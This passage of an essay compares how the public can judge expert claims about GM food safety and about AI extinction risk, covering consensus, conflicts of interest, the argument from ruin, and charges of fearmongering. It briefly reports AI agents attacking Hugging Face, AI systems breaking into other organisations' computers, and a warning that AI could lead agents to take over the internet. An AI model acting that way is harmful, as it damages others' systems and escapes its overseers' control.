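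Nobody has measured r for opinions about AI catastrophe, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. The tournament report, as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, found that 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many of them had presumably heard the same arguments from the same people. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so temperament may influence the figures as much as knowledge of AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show that one belongs in the AI safety community.

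The sceptics may be just as alike, and so may plant scientists, who share their training and often their funders. Goldman argues that if a guru's followers would repeat whatever he told them, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond his own word, whereas a colleague who would have noticed his mistake adds a good deal. The agreement on GM food is strong because it rests on several kinds of evidence that would go wrong in different ways. A badly designed rat trial, for example, would not affect the finding that coeliac disease rose at similar rates in Britain and the United States. People who worry about AI can point to different kinds of evidence about present systems, such as experiments on deception and the attack on Hugging Face, but they all rely on much the same reasoning to conclude from it that AI could cause extinction.

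### Interests on both sides of the GM research

Goldman also suggests that novices look for interests that might bias an expert. Companies have a large stake in research on GM crops, and they do much of it themselves because regulators expect developers to supply safety data. In a 2011 paper in Food Policy, Johan Diels and colleagues examined 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of GM products. Articles with an author employed by the industry were much more likely to favour the product, but industry funding alone made no detectable difference.

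In a 2016 paper in PLOS ONE, Thomas Guillemaud and colleagues examined 672 articles on how well Bt crops control pests and how soon the pests become resistant. Bt crops make an insect-killing protein that comes from a bacterium. About 40 per cent of the articles had a financial tie to a GM company, and these reached conclusions that suited GM companies 50 per cent more often than the others did.

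Defenders of the research reply that a link between industry ties and favorable results doesn't prove bias. Companies drop most of their failed products before anyone writes a paper about them, so their employees mostly publish on products that work. Academics are also freer to look for hazards. In a 2015 count published in Nature Biotechnology, Miguel Sánchez found that most studies of food and feed safety had no identifiable tie to a developer. He worked for ChileBio, an association supported by biotechnology companies, so skeptical readers will want to check his count too.

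Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in PLOS ONE in 2017 that six of the 20 members of the National Academies committee on GM crops had financial interests, such as patents or company research money, that the committee's report did not disclose. The Academies replied that all the members had complied with its rules and that Krimsky and Schwab were applying their own definition of a conflict. Even by that definition, the other 14 members had no conflict. Many of the committee's findings were also unwelcome to the industry.

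Opponents of GM crops have interests too. Séralini's rat study received money through an association with links to Auchan and Carrefour, two French supermarket chains, when retailers were marketing food as free of GM ingredients. A novice who rejects every study with an interested party behind it will have few left on either side. A more useful test is whether people with less at stake get the same result from similar work, and the two publicly funded trials did not reproduce Séralini's finding. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, so the forecaster's motives matter more, and the heads of AI companies have reasons both to warn and to reassure.

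### Doubt among the people closest to a technology

People who work on a technology have a stake in it, but they also know where it is weak. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance systems, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people who produced the accuracy figures knew how uncertain some of them were. The most confident people were managers, officers and others who were committed to the missiles and used the figures without having produced them. Outsiders who distrusted the programme or preferred a rival weapon also had strong doubts. MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty against distance from the work of producing the figures, and called the dip in the middle the "certainty trough".

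O'Donovan and colleagues apply the same expectation from the sociology of technology in their survey of AI researchers, and conclude that people should be sceptical of assessments by anyone with a political or financial stake. The certainty trough gives a novice a reason to take notice when engineers at an AI company say they don't know whether they can control what they are building, even if the company's investors sound confident. It also suggests giving less weight to the more sweeping endorsements of GM food, which have often come from advocates and officials, than to the committee that listed the weaknesses of its own evidence.

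MacKenzie's trough describes how certain people are, not how pessimistic they are. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of doom is as certain as someone who is 99 per cent sure of safety. Insiders' doubts are useful, but insiders don't always have the doubts that MacKenzie's pattern predicts. Myanna Lahsen, who observed climate modellers at work, argued in 2005 that they could become so attached to their models that they were sometimes less alert to the models' faults than other atmospheric scientists were.

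### The argument from ruin

Some opponents of GM crops think it is a mistake to rely on the consensus at all. Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, argued this in 2014 in *The Precautionary Principle*, written with Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. They accept that people should weigh most risks against the benefits, because most harms stay local and society recovers. They make an exception for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system.

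Taleb and colleagues base their argument partly on arithmetic. If an activity carries a probability p of ruin each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is. For example, a hypothetical risk of one in a thousand each year leaves about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. A good average result does not offset this risk, because ruin rules out any later gains. They therefore want anyone who introduces such an activity to show that it is safe, and they do not accept a record of no harm so far as proof, because a rare disaster may give no sign before it happens.

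Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary principle to GM crops because living things reproduce and cross borders and because farmers plant the same few varieties over enormous areas. They exempt nuclear power because they consider its accidents local. They answer critics who object that they are not biologists by saying that a gambler who wants to know the odds at roulette doesn't ask the carpenter who made the wheel. If that argument is sound, it is also a reason not to defer to AI researchers about the odds of catastrophe.

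Many warnings about AI make the same argument, that the harm would be worldwide and permanent, so even a small chance of it is intolerable and the builders must first prove their systems safe. The one-sentence statement of 2023 does not depend on a particular probability of extinction. The prohibition that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025 puts the burden of proof on the builders, as Taleb and colleagues did for GM crops.

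Critics of the GM version say that it lacks a plausible route to ruin. Nobody has explained how insect-resistant maize would bring down the world's ecosystems, and maize can hardly reproduce without farmers. The National Academies' committee found that genes had moved from GM crops into wild relatives, but found no case in which this had harmed the environment. Critics also say that if genetic engineering carries no special hazard, Taleb and colleagues ought to object to plants bred with radiation too, since it changes them in ways breeders can't fully predict. Taleb and colleagues answer that traditional breeding proceeds slowly and locally, so failures show up before they spread. That is true of a farmer who saves her own seed, but much less true of a modern variety that companies sell across a continent within a few years.

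Critics of AI warnings have to answer specialists who have described in detail how AI could lead to catastrophe. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. The reviewer divides their case into three steps: people will build AI of superhuman intelligence, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power well. He finds the second step the weakest. He argues that building the atomic bomb took a government's resources as well as intelligence, and that a rogue system would begin with almost nothing. People could also use other AI models that were nearly as capable to help defend themselves.

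The reviewer mainly objects that living things, wars and societies are so complex that even a superhuman mind could not predict them without slow experiments. Taleb and colleagues instead treat nature's complexity as a reason for worry, arguing that nobody can be sure a new crop is safe. The two positions are compatible, since a system too complex to control may still be easy to wreck by accident. But anyone who finds complexity reassuring about AI should expect GM sceptics to cite it as a reason for caution.

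Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the form of the argument, comparing it to Pascal's wager, in which the slightest chance that God exists justifies belief because the stakes are infinite. If the loss is large enough, any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice, whether or not there is evidence for that probability. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this problem by limiting their principle to irreversible harms that can spread everywhere. This excludes most risks, but AI meets these conditions more easily than GM maize does, since software can be copied around the world in seconds.

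A person can consistently find the argument from ruin persuasive about AI but not about GM crops. She can say that biologists have looked for a route from GM crops to ruin and have not found a credible one, while AI researchers have proposed several for AI and disagree about how plausible they are. But her reasoning then depends on how likely each disaster is, a question Taleb and colleagues hoped to make unnecessary.

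## When a warning is fearmongering

The argument from ruin allows people to warn of a disaster even if they think it unlikely. Someone who only wants to frighten an audience can use it too, since nobody can rule out a disaster that hasn't happened. Opponents often call such warnings fearmongering. Defenders of GM crops have accused Greenpeace of it, and a White House adviser and a Turing Award winner have made the same accusation against people who warn about AI. This charge is more serious than saying a warning is wrong, because it concerns the speaker's honesty or care. It therefore needs evidence about the speaker as well as the danger.

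### Four tests

Fearmongering is knowingly or recklessly spreading alarm that the speaker's evidence does not support, usually for gain. To judge a warning, a listener can ask whether the evidence supports the alarm and whether the speaker believes the warning, gains from it, and admits how uncertain it is.

A warning is fearmongering if it is more alarming than the evidence justifies. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge may say that the bridge could collapse, but she needs more evidence than the crack to say that it will collapse this week. If her evidence justifies the alarm, she isn't fearmongering, even if her only motive is her fee.

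A speaker who spreads an alarm she thinks is false is lying. Sincerity is only a partial defence, because someone who never checked her claim, or ignored what she found, has been reckless about frightening people. Listeners can't see what a speaker believes, but if she explains how she reached her conclusion and how sure she is, they can judge how much weight to give the warning.

Whether the speaker gains from the warning is the weakest of the four tests. Dentists earn money treating the tooth decay they warn about, but the decay is still real. A speaker's interest is only a reason to examine her evidence more closely.

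These tests allow for honest mistakes. The biologists behind the 1974 moratorium overestimated some dangers, but they admitted their uncertainty and relaxed once they had measurements. The tests also allow for honest warnings of unlikely events. About seven in ten tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are not followed by a tornado. But its forecasters have radar evidence, they don't claim certainty, and spending half an hour in a basement is a small burden compared with being caught in a tornado. Asking people for a much larger sacrifice requires better evidence or the threat of a much worse disaster.

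A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the late 1990s, engineers predicted that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the engineers had been right and others that they had exaggerated, and the lack of failures is consistent with both. But Italy, which prepared much less than the United States, also had few failures, which suggests that some of the alarm was excessive, though engineers did find and fix real faults. If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, people will have the same argument again, without a comparison like Italy to help settle it.

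### "Frankenfood" and Golden Rice

Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to the New York Times in June 1992, shortly after the US government decided that most GM foods would need no special approval. He was joking, but campaigners adopted the word, and British newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food" when the dispute in Britain peaked in the late 1990s.

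The word "Frankenfood" doesn't name a specific harm, so no feeding trial could refute it, and it gives a speaker no way to say how sure she is. It suggests that genetic engineering makes food monstrous whatever gene is involved, an idea the US National Academy of Sciences had rejected in 1987. Some people who used the word were objecting to corporate control of food or to interference with nature, and toxicology doesn't address either complaint. But a shopper who hears the word is likely to think the food will hurt her. A campaigner who knows this and uses it without evidence of harm is at least reckless.

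The most bitter accusations concern Golden Rice. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues described this rice, which they had engineered to make beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year and that half of them die within a year of going blind.

Greenpeace opposed golden rice from the start. In 2001 it calculated that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked golden rice a day to get enough vitamin A. The early version did contain little beta-carotene, although its developers disputed Greenpeace's assumptions. In 2005 researchers at the seed company Syngenta reported a version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene, so the calculation no longer applied to the crop that breeders were working on.

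In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter calling on Greenpeace to end its campaign against Golden Rice and against GM crops in general. They accused Greenpeace of misrepresenting the risks and benefits and of supporting the destruction of field trials. They closed by asking how many poor people must die before the world considers this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking the rice. Wilhelmina Pelegrina, a campaigner at its South-East Asian branch, said that Golden Rice had failed as a solution after more than 20 years of research and was not on sale anywhere. She accused companies of overhyping it to win approval for more profitable GM crops, and recommended varied diets instead.

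Greenpeace had the stronger case about the delay, at least in 2016. The International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the crop, had reported two years earlier that its leading version yielded less than ordinary rice. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, thought such breeding problems explained the delay better than activism did. Potrykus blamed the rules for GM crops, which campaigners had fought to make strict. The laureates had good evidence that vitamin A deficiency kills children, but not that Greenpeace was causing those deaths by holding back a crop that wasn't ready, and they didn't mention this doubt. Judged by the evidence, their talk of a "crime against humanity" was more exaggerated than many of Greenpeace's own warnings.

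Greenpeace's safety warnings are harder to defend. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States examined Golden Rice in 2017 and 2018 and raised no safety concerns, but Greenpeace went on warning of unknown dangers to health and the environment. The American regulators added that the rice contained too little beta-carotene to justify a nutritional claim on the American label. The Philippines approved the crop for planting in 2021, but Greenpeace and a farmers' group went to court, and the judges revoked the permit in April 2024. Greenpeace can therefore no longer say that nobody is blocking the rice.

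Neither side seems to have been lying. Greenpeace depends on donations, and Richard Roberts, who organised the letter, works for a company that sells enzymes to genetic engineers. But both had held their views for years, and these interests are too weak to explain much. Both sides did lack candour, because each left out the facts that the other would have mentioned.

### Who makes the charge over AI

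In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in an essay that people should think of AI as a mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine, and that some fear of it is appropriate. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending an industry's rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

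In October 2023, Yann LeCun told Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, that if "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. In November 2025, when a US senator expressed alarm at Anthropic's report that Chinese hackers had used its model Claude, LeCun told him that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him.

These accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist who has invested in technology companies. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made both remarks, and Meta was giving away models that strict rules might have made illegal to release. He now runs an AI company of his own. If the gain test were enough to discredit Anthropic's warnings, it would also discredit these accusations.

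Journalists and writers outside the industry have less at stake and make a different complaint. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the November 2026 issue of Prospect, Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are dangerous because they are products of genius, and that politicians and interviewers are poorly equipped to question it. He considers the probabilities a side issue, since the industry has already won once people argue on its terms. He adds that the industry now seems to believe the myth itself, so he is accusing it of recklessness or self-deception rather than lying.

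In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) calls the threat of extinction "completely unsubstantiated" and says the people who assert it are unqualified to do so. He thinks the panic misdirects attention from the more ordinary problem that the regulators who should protect the public no longer function.

### September 2026

Ball and Bode were both writing about the same few days. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. When he resigned on 8 September, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under rather than fake,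 and that he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment researcher, replied that Coxon was right and that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because AI systems were beginning to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown that AI systems could do things their developers never intended. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee,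 that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic would take only the first step on its own. Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent the time on alignment.

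Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's post. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and that the first trades were at $111.50.

The coincidence encouraged suspicion. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale, while others saw it as a proposal that was far too timid. People who suspect the companies usually think they are trying to sell the product, distract attention from the harm AI already does, or win rules that protect the leading firms.

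In October 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had challenged Steven Pinker's record on AI, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that all three stories are clearly false. He argued that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, and that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also thought the stories would be "incredibly dumb" as plots.

### Fear as a sales pitch

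The simplest suspicion is that Anthropic advertises its product by calling it dangerous, because a system clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough for ordinary business tasks such as accounting. Anthropic is also known for being careful, and customers and recruits would have no reason to prefer it on that basis if AI were harmless. Quartz made a similar observation about an essay that Amodei published in January 2026, saying it also read "as a positioning statement".

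Anthropic's share sale is a good place to look for this motive, because a company that uses fear to sell would likely do so when it has the most to sell. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It gave 93 of the 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But American law requires companies to disclose risks, and shareholders may sue a company that leaves one out. Much of what Anthropic wrote also treats catastrophe as a commercial problem. For instance, it warned that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business.

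In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who fears AI catastrophe, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in its prospectus, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and played the danger down "quite a lot". He thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. The sales theory predicts the opposite, although Mowshowitz would find almost any company's account of the danger too mild.

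Investors had other reasons to buy, such as Anthropic's revenue, which was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The warnings can also hurt the company. Moran notes that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm, and a chief executive's published fears are useful to such plaintiffs.

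Alexander's evidence counts most strongly against the idea that the companies invented the fear. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with other worried people in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he helped start OpenAI. Elon Musk said in 2014 that people building AI were "summoning the demon". Musk had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, though Alexander states that he had no business ventures in AI at the time. Musk said he invested to keep an eye on them, which fits Alexander's larger point.

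All this shows that the fear came before the companies, but they may still gain from it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to put safety first, then built a business whose reputation depends on doing so. People can profit from a belief they sincerely hold, and when they do, they have little incentive to question it.

### Distraction from present harms

The second suspicion, as Alexander summarises it, is that newspaper space given to human extinction can't go to plagiarism or to the water that data centres use. Bode's evidence is the coverage of September 2026, in which he noticed that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared. He agrees that AI is dangerous and worries about automated hacking, new biological weapons, and companies that use software to refuse people health care, but he thinks stories about software wiping out humanity make these dangers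 harder to see.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this idea in three experiments published in 2025 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Some of their 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how much they worried about various dangers.

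Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, so the extinction warnings did not crowd out other concerns. In every group, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that frightened readers forget everything else. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, because participants give up nothing by reading a few headlines, while an editor has only one front page and a legislative committee has a limited number of days. A few headlines in a survey also differ from a week in which extinction leads the news. Nobody has yet shown that September's coverage displaced work on present harms, and Bode's impression of the coverage isn't a measurement. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't test the version of the claim Bode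 cares about most.

It is also unclear what the companies would gain. In the weeks before Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Amodei cited one of these incidents as a reason to slow the industry down, which would be unwise if he wanted people to stop thinking about them.

### Rules that favour the leaders

Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular of the three theories, and it also has the best evidence. If governments decide that AI is too dangerous for most people to build, the firms they still trust will face less competition. LeCun worried mainly about open models, which anyone can download and modify. A rule that holds developers responsible for what a model does after release burdens a company such as Anthropic, which keeps its models on its own computers, but it could put a company that gives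 its models away out of business.

A slowdown could also help whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and was preparing to tell investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Alberto thinks that other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back the country's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

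Sacks's accusation was weaker. The main law Anthropic had supported at the time, California's SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Amodei pointed out in his reply that month. The law binds Anthropic and exempts start-ups from those duties. The exemption doesn't answer LeCun's objection, because it doesn't cover large companies that release open models.

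Alexander replies that Altman was asking for regulation before he had a company to protect. But in the same 2015 post, Altman hoped that regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", and ten months later he was running a laboratory that considered itself one of the good guys. He may have been sincere, but people rarely propose rules that treat their own side as the bad one, and sincerity doesn't help them notice this.

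Whether a rule amounts to regulatory capture depends on what it does, not on why someone asked for it. A rule that entrenches Anthropic would be bad for competition, and a rule that prevents a disaster would be good, whether or not Amodei is honest. Governments can therefore examine a proposal for capture without first deciding whether the person making it is a fearmonger. Karpf also moves the question away from motives when he asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all.

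### The September warnings against the four tests

Most of Bode's criticism is about evidence, but some of it misstates what Coxon and Hubinger claimed. He writes that Coxon expects software to gain full human-level awareness and that Hubinger gave odds on its becoming sentient, but neither man said so in his post. They fear extremely capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, and such systems needn't be conscious. Their evidence is still indirect, and no figure such as 10 per cent can be derived from it.

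He expressed more uncertainty than the headlines conveyed. He presented the figure as his personal view, and wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reported these qualifications, but anyone who saw only the headline would have missed them. He did not explain how he arrived at his figure or mention that colleagues in his field would put it near zero.

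An audience can also understand a number differently from the person who gives it. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Boeing's engineers would base such a figure on crash records and stress tests, and readers outside the AI laboratories could easily mistake Hubinger's figure for the same kind of measurement. This is a failure of communication more than of honesty, but a researcher whose post reaches millions has some duty to foresee it.

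Coxon claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and he was in a position to know what many of his colleagues thought, though not all. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed the July letter asking the US government to help find ways of pacing AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The letter shows that many insiders are uneasy about the pace, which is a weaker claim than Coxon's. According to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report in Yeniçağ, he also wrote that executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press and express their fears in private. If so, the companies' public statements have understated the alarm inside them. Outsiders have only the word of people like Coxon for this, though Hubinger's reply makes it more believable.

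*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with the claim that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, before it turns to the danger. The promise is as speculative as the threat, and a reader who thinks the threat is hype should probably think the same of the promise. Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Researchers should have a good idea by September 2027 whether AI systems have anything like that ability. If the systems don't, his next warning will deserve less attention, unless the ability failed to appear because companies slowed down.

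By these tests, the September warnings were alarming and imprecise, and the people who gave them appear to have believed them. To call the warnings fearmongering, critics would have to show that Hubinger or Amodei had no reasonable basis for serious concern, and they haven't. They have a better case against the exact numbers, and against the assumption that building AI qualifies someone to forecast the end of the world.

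### Resigning, staying and continuing to build

Some people judge the sincerity of a warning by conduct, because saying that AI may kill everyone is easier than acting on it. Coxon gave up his equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, since employees have to stay for six before their shares belong to them. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he therefore no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers who had resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably kept their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though Alexander writes that refusing could have cost him $2 million.

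Self-interest is a poor explanation for Coxon's resignation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and a famous resignation can bring rewards, but someone who wanted money could have waited two months. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believed his warning but weak evidence that the warning is true, since people also give up careers for mistaken beliefs. Nor does it show that Anthropic had done something scandalous. Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners if the race went on.

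Hubinger stayed. His job is to make AI safer, and if he left, the company would go on building it with one fewer person doing that work. His choice still looks insincere to many people, who think that anyone who believed his employer might help to kill everyone would leave. But doctors who stay in a hospital during an epidemic don't show by staying that they think the disease is harmless. The argument for staying is weaker for someone in Coxon's old job, since pretraining makes models more capable. Stanciuc attributes the two men's choices to "a trap", not hypocrisy. Everyone involved seems to think the risk is real, and nobody thinks that stopping alone would help, because the least worried developers would take the lead.

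Coxon accepted that many colleagues reason this way. He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the ...". He thought it took extraordinary confidence to conclude that no better course was available. He also told Mills that the reasoning sometimes seemed to rest on "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Each company can believe that its rivals will do worse, and that belief is very convenient for anyone who wants to keep building.

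Amodei's conduct is harder to interpret than either employee's, because he can change what his company does. He and his fellow founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so other shareholders cannot force them to hurry. But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. The company needs rapid growth to pay these bills, so the founders have made it very expensive to slow down.

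Amodei defends building AI by arguing that refusing would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He adds that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice, because the size of the risk depends on how people build it. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to superintelligence to set an example makes others race too, and that it could set the same example from second place. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and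 that sometimes it had little choice.

Anthropic's prospectus contains the most awkward evidence. In September, Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as one of his two reasons for slowing down. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will not slow down alone. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton business school, who says the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

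None of this proves that Amodei is insincere about the danger. His proposal is like that of a country that honestly wants disarmament but refuses to disarm first. But he gives up nothing until others accept the offer, so it is weaker evidence of belief than Coxon's resignation. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei went further. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, whatever the business or political pressure. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, and outsiders will be able to judge it the first time a competitor is about to release a model and Anthropic isn't confident that its own is safe.

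## What the public believes and whom it trusts

Few Americans are likely to trust Amodei's promise. In late September 2026, almost three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But about as many shared those leaders' stated fear that AI could threaten human survival. In the GM dispute, by contrast, Americans trusted scientists far more than they trusted food companies, yet most disagreed with scientists about whether GM food is safe.

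### The gap over GM food

Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015) compares a telephone survey of 2,002 American adults in August 2014 with an online survey of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that autumn. Of the scientists, 88 per cent called GM food safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of the public. This gap of 51 percentage points was the largest on any of the 13 issues in the two surveys. The gap was 42 points on animal research and 37 on whether people are causing climate change. The public was less cautious than the scientists about offshore oil drilling, with support 20 points higher.

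Fifty-seven per cent of the public called GM food unsafe. Pew Research Center's *5 key findings on what Americans and scientists think about science* offers a possible reason: 67 per cent thought scientists lacked a clear understanding of the health effects of GM crops. People who think this can know that scientists call GM food safe and still discount their opinion. They were right that long-term studies of people were lacking, but scientists had a good deal of other evidence, which most of the public had probably never heard of.

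In 2016 Pew changed its question and asked 1,480 adults to compare GM food with other food. It found that 39 per cent thought GM food was worse for people's health, 48 per cent thought it was neither better nor worse, and 10 per cent thought it was better. Two years later, the share who thought it was worse had risen to 49 per cent. Respondents in 2016 also knew little about scientific opinion. Only 14 per cent thought that almost all scientists considered GM food safe to eat, and about half thought that half of scientists or fewer did.

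IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*, an essay about lost trust in technology, claims that the share of Americans who consider GM food safe fell from 37 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent in 2020. Both figures come from Pew, but the two surveys asked different questions. The later one let people say they didn't know enough to judge, and a third of Americans did. The share who called GM food unsafe also fell, from 57 to 38 per cent. Both shares would be expected to fall once undecided people had that option, so the figures are poor evidence that Americans lost confidence in GM food after 2014.

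The 2020 figures come from a Pew study of 20 countries and territories, in which Americans appear fairly relaxed compared with people elsewhere. In the typical country, 48 per cent called GM food unsafe and only 13 per cent called it safe. In Russia, 70 per cent called it unsafe.

### Telling people that scientists agree

When people don't know that scientists agree, a consensus message tells them what share of scientists hold a view, in the hope that they will come to hold it too. Sander van der Linden and colleagues set out the theory for climate change in 2015. In their account, people who hear the message correct their idea of what scientists think, which makes them more likely to believe the claim and, in turn, more willing to support action. The researchers called the perceived consensus a "gateway" to the other beliefs. Others soon tried the method on GM food.

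A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues in Psychological Science combined 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. Seeing a consensus message once raised people's estimate of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a message would think scientists more united than about 71 per cent of people who saw none, and would believe the claim more firmly than about 55 per cent of them. If the message had no effect, both figures would be 50 per cent. The results for GM food and climate change were very similar.

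Telling people that 88 per cent of scientists agree GM food is safe changes their estimate of scientific opinion more than their own belief about its safety, because the message states that fact directly and few people have any reason to resist it. To conclude that GM food is safe, a person must also believe that scientists understand the subject, and in 2014 two-thirds of Americans thought scientists didn't know enough about it. The message gives those people no reason to think scientists are well informed.

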